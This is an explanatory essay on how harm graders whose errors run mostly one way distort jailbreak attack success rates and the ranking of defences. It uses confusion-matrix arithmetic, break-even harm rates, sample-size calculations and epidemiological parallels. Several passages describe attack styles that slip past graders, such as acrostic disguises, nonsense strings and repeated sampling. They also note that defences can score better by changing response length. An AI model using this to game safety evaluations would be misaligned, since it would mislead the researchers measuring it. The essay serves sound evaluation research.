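# One-sided errors in automatic graders and the ranking of AI safety methods

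## What does it mean for a grader to be lenient in one direction?

An automatic grader is a program that reads an AI model's output and labels it harmful or harmless. Some graders are lists of keywords, some are trained classifiers, and many are now general language models prompted with a definition of harm. Safety research depends on them because one experiment can produce tens of thousands of outputs, far more than people can read.

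Researchers use the grader's labels to rank safety methods. To score a model, they send it a list of harmful requests and count the outputs that the grader flags as harmful. To score an attack (usually a "jailbreak", which rewrites requests to get past a model's refusals), they do the same with the rewritten requests, and the share flagged is called the attack success rate, or ASR. To score a defence, they switch it on and count again. Researchers want to know the harm rate, the true share of outputs that are harmful, but these tests measure the flagged rate, the share that the grader labels harmful. A grader whose mistakes run mostly in one direction makes the flagged rate differ from the harm rate.

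The wording of a grader's prompt can greatly change how many responses it flags. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and graded the same responses twelve times, with the same grading model and definition of harm but a differently worded prompt each time. For DeepSeek V3, one of the six, the share of responses flagged ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so we cannot tell from the experiment which wording came closest to the truth. That would require comparing the grader's labels with reference labels, which are usually human judgments.

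### The four possible verdicts

Suppose people have read 1,000 outputs and judged 200 harmful and 800 harmless, and a grader then labels the same 1,000. "Positive" here means "labelled harmful". Each output falls into one of four cells:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 180 (true positives) | 160 (false positives) | 340 |
| Grader does not flag it | 20 (false negatives) | 640 (true negatives) | 660 |
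| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Medicine uses the same table for diagnostic tests, with disease in place of harm, and most of the vocabulary comes from there. Three measures come from reading down the columns:

- **Sensitivity**, which computer scientists call **recall**, is the share of truly harmful outputs that the grader flags: 180 of 200, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of truly harmless outputs that it leaves alone: 640 of 800, or 80%.
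- The **false positive rate** is one minus specificity: 160 of 800, or 20%.

**Precision** is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful, which is 180 of the 340 in the top row, or 53%. This grader catches nearly all the harmful outputs, but almost half of what it flags is harmless. It flags 34% of outputs, while only 20% are harmful.

Youden's J, the subject of *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, condenses the columns into one number: sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.7. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that flags at random has a J of 0. Negative values do occur. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, ran seven graders over some 35,000 responses to Chinese-language requests that the researchers had disguised in various ways. One grader, PolyGuard, flagged 43% of the unsafe responses and 69% of the safe ones, which makes its J about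 −0.25. (Their reference labels came mostly from strong language models, with experts auditing samples.)

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 82% in the worked table, but a grader that never flagged anything would reach 80%. The same thing happens with real graders. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on 330 responses, 73 of which human annotators had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The grader from JailbreakBench, a prompted language model, was right 85.5% of the time, but its precision was only 64.7%. A grader that flagged nothing would have been right 78% of the time.

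### Lenient towards what?

Researchers often call a grader lenient, strict or permissive. These words are unclear unless the reader knows which label the grader gives too readily, and researchers use them for errors in either direction.

In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of the psychological safety of chatbots, the most lenient of three graders is the one that flags the fewest failures. It flagged 9.7% of crisis turns, while the most critical grader flagged 30.8%. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) likewise calls a grading policy lenient if it makes "safe" the easier verdict. But in *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, "permissive" graders are those that readily count an attack as successful. When the benchmark counted a success only if three graders agreed, the measured success of attacks that had relied on permissive graders fell the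 most.

Outside safety, a lenient grader is usually one that passes bad work. *OSReward* (2026) examines graders that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, and finds that they wrongly accept failures three times as often as they wrongly reject successes. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes the same tendency as a high true positive rate with a low true negative rate, but "positive" there means a correct output, so the terms must be redefined before they are applied to harm.

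In all of these usages, a lenient grader passes the candidate. But in safety research, passing a model or a defence means a verdict of "harmless", while passing an attack means a verdict of "harmful", so "lenient" can refer to opposite errors. It is safer to name the error. An over-flagging grader has high recall and poor precision, and an under-flagging grader has the reverse.

Who benefits follows directly. Take the grader from the worked table, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and a second one with 40% sensitivity and 98% specificity. An attack that truly succeeds on 20% of requests scores 34% with the first grader and 9.6% with the second. A defence that lets through 5% harmful outputs scores 23.5% with the first and 3.9% with the second. Over-flagging flatters the attack and penalises the defence, and under-flagging does the opposite. (If the error rates also differ from one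 attack to another, the grader can change the order of the attacks, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out.)

Some real graders are as lopsided as these. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked a range of language models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small, older models. The more recent gpt-5.4-mini leaned the same way as OLMo but much less, flagging 10% of the benign items and missing 19% of the harmful ones.

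### The same grader where harm is common and where it is rare

Sensitivity and specificity each describe one column of the table, so changing the mix of harmful and harmless outputs does not by itself alter them. Precision draws on both columns, so it moves with the mix. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* illustrates this with a medical test that happens to have the same 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, applied to 1,000 people at two levels of disease. Here is the arithmetic for 1,000 outputs, with two more harm rates added:

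| Harm rate | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 55% | 82% |
| 20% | 180 | 160 | 34% | 53% |
| 5% | 45 | 190 | 23.5% | 19% |
| 1% | 9 | 198 | 20.7% | 4% |

The grader is the same in every row. As harm gets rarer, there are fewer harmful outputs to catch and more harmless ones to flag by mistake. In the last row, nearly every flagged output is a false alarm, and the flagged rate is close to the false positive rate of 20%, where it would stay even if no outputs were harmful.

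The share of unsafe answers varies widely in safety experiments. The four models that Yang and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to 0.9% to 3.4% of plain requests and 12% to 30% of disguised ones. A grader's precision measured on the disguised requests would be badly wrong for the plain ones.

*Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, compares graders on real user traffic, where perhaps a few percent of inputs are harmful. A small version of Qwen3Guard had a precision of 11.4%, while Bielik Guard, a narrower Polish grader, had 77.7%. Yet broad graders like Qwen3Guard do well on test sets with a high share of harmful inputs. One of the paper's test sets is 43.7% harmful and another is entirely harmful. False positives are impossible on the second, so every grader that flags anything has perfect precision. Some of the false alarms on real traffic may reflect a difference of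 policy, since Qwen3Guard covers topics such as privacy and elections that the Polish scheme leaves out. Even so, the test-set scores are a poor guide to how the grader behaves on ordinary traffic.

The harm rate also affects which grader is preferable. When Hu weighted misses and false alarms equally, OLMo-2-7B made the fewest errors of the six open models once 5% or fewer of the items were harmful, even though it misses more than half of the harmful ones. Harmful items were then so rare that its low false positive rate outweighed its misses.

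*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls sensitivity and specificity stable for practical purposes, but allows that features of the population can shift them. This exception matters a lot for graders, because the kind of output changes along with the amount of harm. In the study by Yang and colleagues, some requests hid a harmful phrase in the first letters of successive lines. None of the seven graders caught more than about a quarter of the harm in the responses to those requests, though the best grader caught 64% overall.

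### Recall divided by precision

How far off is the flagged rate, then? If a grader's recall and precision are known for a set of outputs, the answer takes one division. Write TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Recall is TP ÷ (TP + FN), and precision is TP ÷ (TP + FP). Divide the first by the second and TP cancels:

recall ÷ precision = (TP + FP) ÷ (TP + FN)

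The top of the right-hand side is the number of outputs flagged and the bottom is the number truly harmful. Dividing both by the total number of outputs gives

**flagged rate ÷ harm rate = recall ÷ precision**

In the worked table, recall divided by precision is 0.90 ÷ 0.53, or 1.7, which matches the ratio of 340 flagged outputs to 200 harmful ones. This identity holds for any grader with at least one true positive, as long as recall and precision are measured on the same outputs. The grader overstates harm when recall exceeds precision and understates it when precision exceeds recall.

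Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, supplies the figures for four graders. The test material was 596 model responses from the validation set of *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests that comes with its own trained classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority as the reference label. One grader was the HarmBench classifier. The other three were general language models with a short grading prompt. Gao's figures imply that 270 of the 596 responses were harmful, a harm rate of 45%, and they also give the number that each grader flagged:

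| Grader | Precision | Recall | Recall ÷ precision | Responses flagged | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 1.17 | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.80 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.19 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.07 | 18 | 3% |

The attack success rate computed from these responses could range from 3% to 53%, depending on the grader. The classifier overstates the rate by about a sixth, and the smallest language model flags 16 of the 270 harmful responses.

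Phi-3.5-mini understates harm by a fifth because it misses 95 harmful responses and raises only 41 false alarms. Its precision is slightly lower than the classifier's, so precision alone would wrongly suggest that it overstates harm at least as much. Accuracy doesn't show the direction of error either. HarmBench reported that its classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, and Gao measured 90.1%. Neither figure separates false alarms from misses, though 52 of the classifier's 59 errors in Gao's test were false alarms.

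Which way a grader leans has to be measured, because its type does not settle it. Gao contrasts trained classifiers, which flag too much, with prompted language models, which miss too much. The four rows fit that contrast, but I would not expect it to hold in general, and other studies contradict it. Gao's three language models are small and old, and their prompt was not tuned. Four of the seven graders that Yang and colleagues tested are purpose-built safety models with clearly higher precision than recall; one of them, WildGuard, had a precision of 65% and a recall of 23%. In the other direction, the JailbreakBench grader in Mu's comparison is a prompted language model with a precision of 64.7%. Mu's figures imply a recall of about 75%, so it overstated harm by about 16%.

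Nor does the lean stay put when the harm rate changes. The flagged rate is exactly right when false positives and false negatives are equal in number, since they then cancel. That happens at one particular harm rate:

break-even harm rate = false positive rate ÷ (false positive rate + miss rate)

where the miss rate is one minus sensitivity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this point for graders that label answers correct or incorrect, and the algebra is the same with "harmful" in place of "correct". Their example has a false positive rate of 30% and a miss rate of 10%. Such a grader overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it. For gpt-5.4-mini, with the error rates that Hu measured, the break-even point is about 33%. On Hu's half-harmful test set the model under-flags. With the same error rates and a harm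 rate of 5%, it would flag about 13% of outputs and overstate the harm more than twofold.

### Moving the threshold

Many graders first give each output a score, such as a probability of harm between 0 and 1, and then flag every output whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more outputs and unflags none, so recall and the false positive rate can each rise or stay level but can't fall. Precision usually falls, because the grader was less sure that the newly flagged outputs were harmful. Raising the threshold has the opposite effects. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, so choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve. A better grader has a better curve, whereas changing the threshold only trades false positives against missed harmful outputs.

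Qwen3Guard shows how much that choice can affect the measured rate of harm. It labels responses safe, unsafe or disputed, and the researcher has to decide how to count the disputed ones. In tests by Yang and colleagues, counting them as safe gave a recall of 45%, a false positive rate of 7% and a precision of 63%. Counting them as unsafe raised recall to 60%, but it also raised the false positive rate to 15% and lowered precision to 50%. By the identity, the first choice understates the rate of harm by 27% and the second overstates it by 20%. The true rate was about 20%, so the same grader gives a rate of either 15% or 24% for the same responses.

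A prompted grader that returns only a verdict has no numerical threshold to set, but the wording of its instructions has a similar effect. Weng and colleagues gave language-model graders two versions of a safety policy covering the same risks. The strict version used phrases like "must not" and "any violation", while the softer one used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to soft changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the grader, and almost every change was from unsafe to safe.

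Researchers can also bias a grader on purpose. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, had a language model score each response for compliance, for relevance to the request, and for how much of the expected harmful content it contained. They counted an attack as successful only if all three scores cleared their thresholds (0.75, 0.75 and 0.5), which reduces false alarms but increases misses. Against 600 human-labelled responses, the false positive rate was 2.3% and the miss rate 23.6%, and the researchers acknowledge that their count of working attacks may be too low. If fewer than about 9% of responses are harmful, however, this grader's false alarms outnumber its misses and it overstates the harm rate.

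## When do a grader's errors shrink the gaps between methods, and when do they reverse the order?

The flagged rate adds together the harmful outputs that the grader catches and the harmless outputs that it flags by mistake:

**flagged rate = sensitivity × harm rate + false positive rate × (1 − harm rate)**

For the grader in the worked table, that gives 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.34, which matches the 340 flagged outputs out of 1,000. Collecting the terms that contain the harm rate gives a shorter form:

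flagged rate = false positive rate + J × harm rate

Youden's J is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. The flagged rate plotted against the harm rate is a straight line that starts at the false positive rate, where no outputs are harmful, and rises by J points for each point of harm.

The ranking keeps its correct order, on average, if every method lies on the same upward line. Methods share a line when the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on all their outputs. Its errors are then equal, which epidemiologists call non-differential misclassification. If either rate differs between methods, the errors are unequal, or differential, and each method has its own line.

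### Equal errors: differences shrink by J, ratios by more

Take two methods, A and B, and a grader with equal errors. The false positive rate appears in both flagged rates, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

flagged rate of A − flagged rate of B = J × (harm rate of A − harm rate of B)

If J is between 0 and 1, the gap between any two methods shrinks but keeps its sign, so the whole expected ranking is correct. A negative J would reverse the ranking. PolyGuard, a real grader, has a J of about −0.25 on disguised Chinese requests, so on those requests it would give the best scores to the most harmful models.

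Safety papers often report ratios instead of differences, for example that a defence cuts harmful answers by two thirds. False positives distort ratios much more, because they add a similar amount to both rates. Moore, Amin and colleagues (2014), in *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, give a worked case from epidemiology, for studies that match names across databases to find out who died or fell ill. A wrong match creates a false event, and a failed match hides a real one. In their example, the event truly happens to 10% of one group and 5% of another, a relative risk of 2. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the observed rates are 13.5% and 9.25%. The difference shrinks only from 5 points to 4.25, as a J of 0.85 predicts, but the relative risk falls to 1.46, which removes more than half of the excess relative risk.

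Errors shrink the relative gap more when events are rare. When Moore and colleagues reduced the two rates to 1% and 0.5%, the measured relative risk was 1.83 instead of 2, even with a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 99%.

Misses alone don't change the ratio between two methods' harm rates. With no false positives, the flagged rate is sensitivity times harm rate, and the sensitivity cancels when we divide one method's flagged rate by the other's. A grader that catches 40% of harm and never raises a false alarm would report harm rates of 6% and 2% as 2.4% and 0.8%. Both figures are far too low, but the first is still three times the second.

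Simulated vaccine studies show how easily this property is lost. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* (Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues, 2023) simulated studies of 10,000 people each and estimated the odds ratio, the odds of infection among the vaccinated divided by the odds among the unvaccinated. When the test had perfect specificity and the same imperfect sensitivity in both groups, the median estimate was only 1% to 3% too high. When specificity was 0.99, the median was 8% to 38% too high across scenarios, some of which also had unequal sensitivity. All of these overestimates made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

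A 1% false positive rate distorts the result so much because infection was rare among the vaccinated. In the scenarios with a true odds ratio of 0.1, only about 2.4% of vaccinated people were infected, and false positives added nearly a full percentage point to that figure. Similarly, a good defence leaves little real harm to find, so false positives make up a larger part of its score than of a bad defence's score.

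The floor set by false positives also makes it easy to conclude wrongly that a new method is no worse than an old one. In *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, Grint, White and colleagues (2026) simulated trials of a new tuberculosis vaccine against the established one. The new vaccine counted as "non-inferior" if the confidence interval for the relative risk of infection stayed below 1.25. Its true risk was 25% higher than the old one's, so only about 2.5% of trials should have found it non-inferior. With a perfectly sensitive test, a specificity of 95% and a true risk of 2% under the old vaccine, 97.8% of trials did. The observed infection rates were 6.9% for the old vaccine and 7.4% for the new one, and most of the recorded infections were false positives. With perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 95%, only 2.2% of trials found the new vaccine non-inferior, close to the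 intended rate. A developer who uses an over-flagging grader to test whether a cheaper defence is as safe as an expensive one could wrongly accept a less safe defence in the same way.

Graders in use can have far higher floors than these medical tests. The grader ensemble behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flags 37.9% of safe responses and misses 16.4% of harmful ones, which gives it a J of about 0.46, because its designers tuned it to miss few harmful responses. If those error rates applied equally to every system, it would flag about 40% of the responses from a system that gave harmful answers 5% of the time, and about 42% from one that gave them 10% of the time. The benchmark's developers warn against treating the rates as precise, but consider the grader stable enough for comparing systems. They also concede that its errors may vary across attacks and systems, in which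 case they would not cancel out in comparisons.

### How many outputs a comparison needs

If a grader's error rates are the same for every method, it preserves the methods' order only on average. *Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal Studies* (Haine, Dohoo and Dufour, 2018) points out that chance can still push an individual estimate the wrong way, and that imperfect tests make real differences harder to detect. So even when a grader ranks methods correctly on average, detecting that order can take more outputs than anyone has collected.

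In this example, two defences have true harm rates of 2% and 6%, and two graders with one-sided errors score both. The over-flagging grader has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a false positive rate of 0.20, close to the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, whose figures imply rates of 0.97 and 0.16. The under-flagging grader has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a false positive rate of 0.01, so it under-flags less severely than Qwen2.5-7B in the same test (0.17 and 0.01).

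| | Perfect grader | Over-flagging grader | Under-flagging grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 1 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Flagged rate at 2% harm | 2% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged rate at 6% harm | 6% | 24.6% | 3.3% |
| Gap | 4 points | 3.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Outputs needed per method | about 370 | about 2,900 | about 1,600 |
| Chance of the wrong order with 400 outputs per method | 0.2% | 15% | 8% |

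The fifth row gives the number of outputs needed for 80% power, meaning that four experiments in five would find a statistically significant difference. It uses the standard approximation for comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level:

outputs per method = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The over-flagging grader has almost twice the J of the under-flagging one, but it requires almost twice as many outputs. The formula divides random variation by the squared gap. A higher J widens the measured gap, which reduces the number of outputs required, but random variation is greater for a rate near 20% than for a rate near 2%. The over-flagging grader preserves 77% of the gap, while its false alarms raise the variation nearly fivefold. The under-flagging grader preserves only 39% of the gap, but it flags so few outputs that the variation falls by about a third.

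The under-flagging grader also measures the size of the improvement more accurately. The better defence allows two thirds less harm than the worse one, but the under-flagging grader shows a 47% reduction and the over-flagging grader shows only 13%.

With no false positives, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.40 would require about 960 outputs per method. False positives on just 1% of harmless outputs raise the requirement to 1,600. Geneticists have found a similar effect. Edwards, Haynes and colleagues (2005), in *Power and sample size calculations in the presence of phenotype errors*, calculated how many patients a study of an Alzheimer's gene would need if some diagnoses were wrong. At a prevalence of 2%, wrongly diagnosing 1% of healthy people raised the number from 486 to 921. In their model, as a disease gets rarer, the increase in sample size needed to offset false positives grows without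 limit, while the increase needed to offset misses falls to zero. The result for misses does not carry over to safety comparisons. The genetic studies recruit patients and healthy controls separately, so a missed patient is just one misclassified person among many controls. In a comparison of harm rates, each missed harmful output removes some of the evidence.

The under-flagging grader has an advantage only when harm is rare. With harm rates of 30% and 34%, the gap is again 4 points, but the over-flagging grader needs about 4,100 outputs per method and the under-flagging one about 7,500. For gaps of this size, the two graders need the same number of outputs when the harm rates average roughly 12%. An over-flagging grader may therefore be better for ranking strong attacks on a weak model, but worse for ranking good defences.

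### Unequal errors: when the order reverses

When the errors are unequal, more data does not help. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example of two systems that each respond harmfully to half of the requests. The grader is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet one system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46.

Given these figures, the grader must have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the system that scores 0.60, and a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the system that scores 0.46. Its accuracy is the same on both systems, as is J, at 0.6. The whole 14-point gap comes from the difference in false positive rates. The system that scores 0.46 could give harmful responses to 73% of requests and still look slightly safer than the other does at 50%.

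The general condition for a reversal follows from the equation for the flagged rate. Suppose A is truly worse than B. Write FPR for the false positive rate, with a subscript for the method whose outputs the grader is reading. B gets the higher score, and the order reverses, when

**FPR_B − FPR_A > J_A × harm_A − J_B × harm_B**

The right-hand side is the part of the measured gap that comes from real harm. The left-hand side is the head start B gets from false positives. Two special cases make the condition easier to use.

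**False positives only.** If the grader catches all harm, the condition becomes

FPR_B × (1 − harm_B) − FPR_A × (1 − harm_A) > harm_A − harm_B

For the order to reverse, the extra false alarms for B, the safer method, must exceed the true gap in harm rates when counted as a share of all its outputs. Suppose the harm rates are 6% for A and 2% for B, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless outputs and 10% of B's. Then A scores 10.7% and B scores 11.8%, although A's true harm rate is three times B's.

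The difference in false positive rates that it takes to reverse the order gets smaller as harm gets rarer. In each row below, A is three times as harmful as B, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless outputs:

| Harm rate of A | Harm rate of B | False positive rate on B above which the order reverses | Difference from A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 52.5% | 47.5 points |
| 6% | 2% | 8.9% | 3.9 points |
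| 0.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% | 0.4 points |

The grader would have to behave very differently on the two methods to reverse their order in the top row, but in the bottom row a difference too small for most validation studies to detect would be enough.

**Misses only.** If the grader raises no false alarms, each flagged rate is sensitivity times harm rate, and the order reverses when

sensitivity_B ÷ sensitivity_A > harm_A ÷ harm_B

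If A's harm rate is again 6% and B's is 2%, the grader reverses their order only if it is more than three times as sensitive to B's harm as to A's. For example, if it catches 25% of A's harmful outputs and 80% of B's, A scores 1.5% and B scores 1.6%. This threshold would be the same if both harm rates were ten times lower, because it depends only on their ratio. When the rates are closer in relative terms, a smaller difference in sensitivity can reverse the order. If A's harm rate were 6% and B's were 5%, sensitivities of 70% for A and 85% for B would be enough.

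Published error rates give some idea of which reversals are realistic. Timm and colleagues broke down the errors of their grader, which leans towards misses, by model and by topic. Its false positive rate was 4.6% on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3.0% on those from every other model. That difference matters little when attacks often succeed, but it can reverse a ranking when they rarely do. If Gemini's true harm rate were 1%, another model's were 3%, and the grader had its overall sensitivity of 76% on both, Gemini could still score higher. The difference in false positive rates is itself uncertain, because the overall rate of 2.3% implies at most 13 false positives among the 600 labelled responses. The grader also missed 33% of successful attacks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so its sensitivity was about 1.3 times as high in cybersecurity. If false positives were negligible,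 an attack that worked mainly on biology requests could therefore succeed up to 1.3 times as often as one that worked mainly on cybersecurity requests and still rank below it.

Larger ratios occur. The best grader in the study by Yang and colleagues was at least 2.5 times as sensitive overall as on requests that hid a harmful phrase in the first letters of their lines. With a ratio that large, a disguise that elicits twice as much harm as the average one could appear to elicit less.

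Epidemiologists have long known that error rates that differ between groups can bias a comparison in either direction. In vaccine simulations by Eusebi and colleagues, a test with no false positives slightly understated the vaccine's effectiveness when the test was more sensitive among the vaccinated than the unvaccinated, and slightly overstated it when the test was less sensitive among the vaccinated.

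*The existence of standard-biased mortality ratios due to death certificate misclassification* (Deckert, 2016) calculates how errors in death certificates could have distorted an observed mortality ratio. The certificates suggested that men in a group of ethnic German immigrants died of cardiovascular disease 0.82 times as often as men in the general German population. But doctors often get the cause of death wrong, especially for old people. If the certificates of people over 70 had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.70 in both groups, the true ratio would be 0.58, a larger difference than the one observed. If they instead had a sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.85 for the immigrants, and a sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.70 for the general population, the true ratio would be 1.16, meaning the immigrants had the higher mortality. Deckert thought this reversal unlikely because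 studies of such immigrants had mostly found lower mortality from all causes too, but safety researchers seldom have a second measure of that kind.

### Measured differences, with and without reversals

Jailbreak studies rarely report a grader's error rates separately for each model or attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues complain. Two studies from 2026 did check their graders in each condition. In both, the errors were uneven across conditions, but the ranking did not change.

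Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then pressured them with different follow-up prompts. An automatic grader marked each response that made an unsupported factual claim, which stands in for harm here. In a sample of 288 responses, the grader's F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, was a respectable 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Each prompt had only 48 responses, so the difference could be partly luck, and a statistical test did not rule out equal rates.

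The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases in which Crayton compared the two sets of labels on the same responses. According to the grader, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral request to reconsider. According to the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points and could easily have been zero. Using the reference labels instead of the grader's also shrank a second gap from 11.3 points to 7.0, but hardly changed a third. So unequal errors can also inflate a gap, or create one where there may be none, which equal errors cannot do on average. The reference labels came from a language model, not from people. A second language model gave similar results, but the two could share mistakes.

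*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) tested attacks that pair a harmful request with an image. A human annotator labelled 250 responses from four experimental conditions and agreed with the grader on 80% of them. Replacing the grader's labels with human ones would shift the measured success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 points, depending on the condition, but none of the main results changed order. Errors that differ by several points between conditions do not reverse an order if the true gaps are larger, but they could reverse the order of two methods only a few points apart.

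### Why a method can change the grader's errors

A grader can have different error rates on different safety methods, even with the same prompt and definition of harm. Safety methods change what models write, and the grader's accuracy depends on the text it grades.

Sometimes one model's safe responses are unusual. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which Claude 2.1 often gave harmless responses that both a rule-based grader and GPT-4 mistook for harmful ones. The researchers in that study noted that this seldom happened with other models. In their reported success rates, the order of two later Claude models also depends on which of the two graders is used.

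Response length may also matter. The HarmBench researchers found that measured attack success fell as they let models write longer responses. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer should not normally make it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the grader's error rates change with length. If they are right, a defence that made a model's responses longer could improve its score without preventing any harm.

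Disclaimers could have a similar effect. A keyword grader counts any response containing a stock apology or refusal as a refusal, so a model trained to apologise before it answers would collect false negatives. Prompted graders can be told to ignore such phrases. For example, the jailbreak benchmark StrongREJECT instructs its grader to ignore disclaimers except in creative writing (the instructions are reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). However, a given grader model may not follow that instruction equally well for every method.

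Attacks can also push the errors the other way. Some add nonsense strings to a request to confuse the model, which may then invent facts or produce garbled text. Invented instructions can look like real help, and earlier work that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss found that such responses caused false positives in commonly used graders. In another study, the grader flagged responses that contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text, and the researchers had to filter them out. An attack that often breaks the model in this way gets more credit for harm it did not cause than a fluent attack does, such as one that argues with the model in ordinary English.

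A grader's design can also make its error rate differ between methods. Crayton's grader used fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for ambiguous ones. In a sample chosen to be difficult, about half of the responses went to the language model, and the grader did worse on those (an F1 score of 0.55, against 0.76 for the rest). The language model received the harder cases, so this doesn't show that it was the weaker part. But if a method makes responses more ambiguous, more of them will go to the language model, and the grader's overall error rate on that method can change even if neither part of the grader does.

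Medical trials can have a closely similar problem when the treatment alters the test. *Measures of clinical malaria in field trials of interventions against Plasmodium falciparum* simulated trials that diagnosed malaria by whether the parasite density in a sick person's blood passed a cut-off. One simulated vaccine raised the test's specificity among its recipients, so fewer of their other illnesses were counted as malaria. The trials then overestimated how well the vaccine prevented malaria. Similarly, an over-flagging grader would make a defence look better than it is if the defence happened to make harmless answers look more clearly harmless.

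### Counting any success in many attempts

Equal errors on single responses can also become unequal errors through the way researchers count. Many attacks try each request several times, and the request counts as a success if the grader flags any of the responses. If the grader wrongly flags each harmless response with probability f, and the mistakes are independent, then the probability of at least one false success in K attempts is

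1 − (1 − f)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of a 1% false positive rate, which rises to 39.5% over 50 attempts. Over 100 attempts it rises to 63%. With a grader that has 99% specificity on single responses, an attack that never works would therefore appear to succeed on 63% of requests if each were attempted 100 times.

False positives that accumulate over repeated attempts can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose one attack makes a single attempt per request and truly succeeds on 40% of requests, while another makes 100 attempts per request and truly succeeds on 5%. A grader that catches all harm and has a 1% false positive rate per response would score the single-attempt attack at 41% and the repeated one at 65%. The error rate per response is the same for both attacks, but the chance of at least one false positive on a request rises from 1% with one attempt to 63%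 with 100.

Misses matter less under the same rule, because the grader needs to catch only one harmful response. If its sensitivity is 40% and an attack produces five harmful responses to a request, it will flag at least one of them 92% of the time (again assuming independence). A grader can therefore flag too few individual responses and still count too many requests as harmful.

Real successes also accumulate over repeated tries, which makes the problem harder to spot. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack sampled 392 responses per request and scored 89%, while its rival got one response per request and scored 31%. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time. To see how much repetition alone could achieve, they sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with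 a setting that makes responses very random. Their grader counted 83% of the requests as successes. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. Even with a perfect grader, comparing a repeated attack with a single attempt would mix up the quality of the attack with the number of tries.

The 63% figure, however, assumes that every request has the same 1% risk of a false alarm on each attempt. If the false alarms were concentrated on a tenth of the requests, at a rate of 10% each, the average would still be 1%, but only about 10% of requests would ever produce a false success, however many attempts the attack made. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found uneven rates of this kind in a study of repeated attacks. On the 20 requests hardest to break, almost all of the successes one grader reported were false, and that grader wrongly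 flagged about 1.4% of the responses. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one false success about three times in four.

Tuberculosis trials involve the same choice about how to count positive tests. Grint and colleagues note that testing people every six months adds new false positives at each round, but requiring two or more positive tests in a row may raise specificity.

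In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), where two people checked 400 responses that a grader had flagged, false positives often affected repeated sampling less than single attempts. Most of the successful runs contained several harmful responses, so a mistake about one of them did not change the result. False positives are most likely to distort results for attacks whose reported successes rest on one flagged response among many. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that relies on repeated attempts fell from first place to last after a correction for the grader's precision.

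## What happens to rankings when the grader flags too much?

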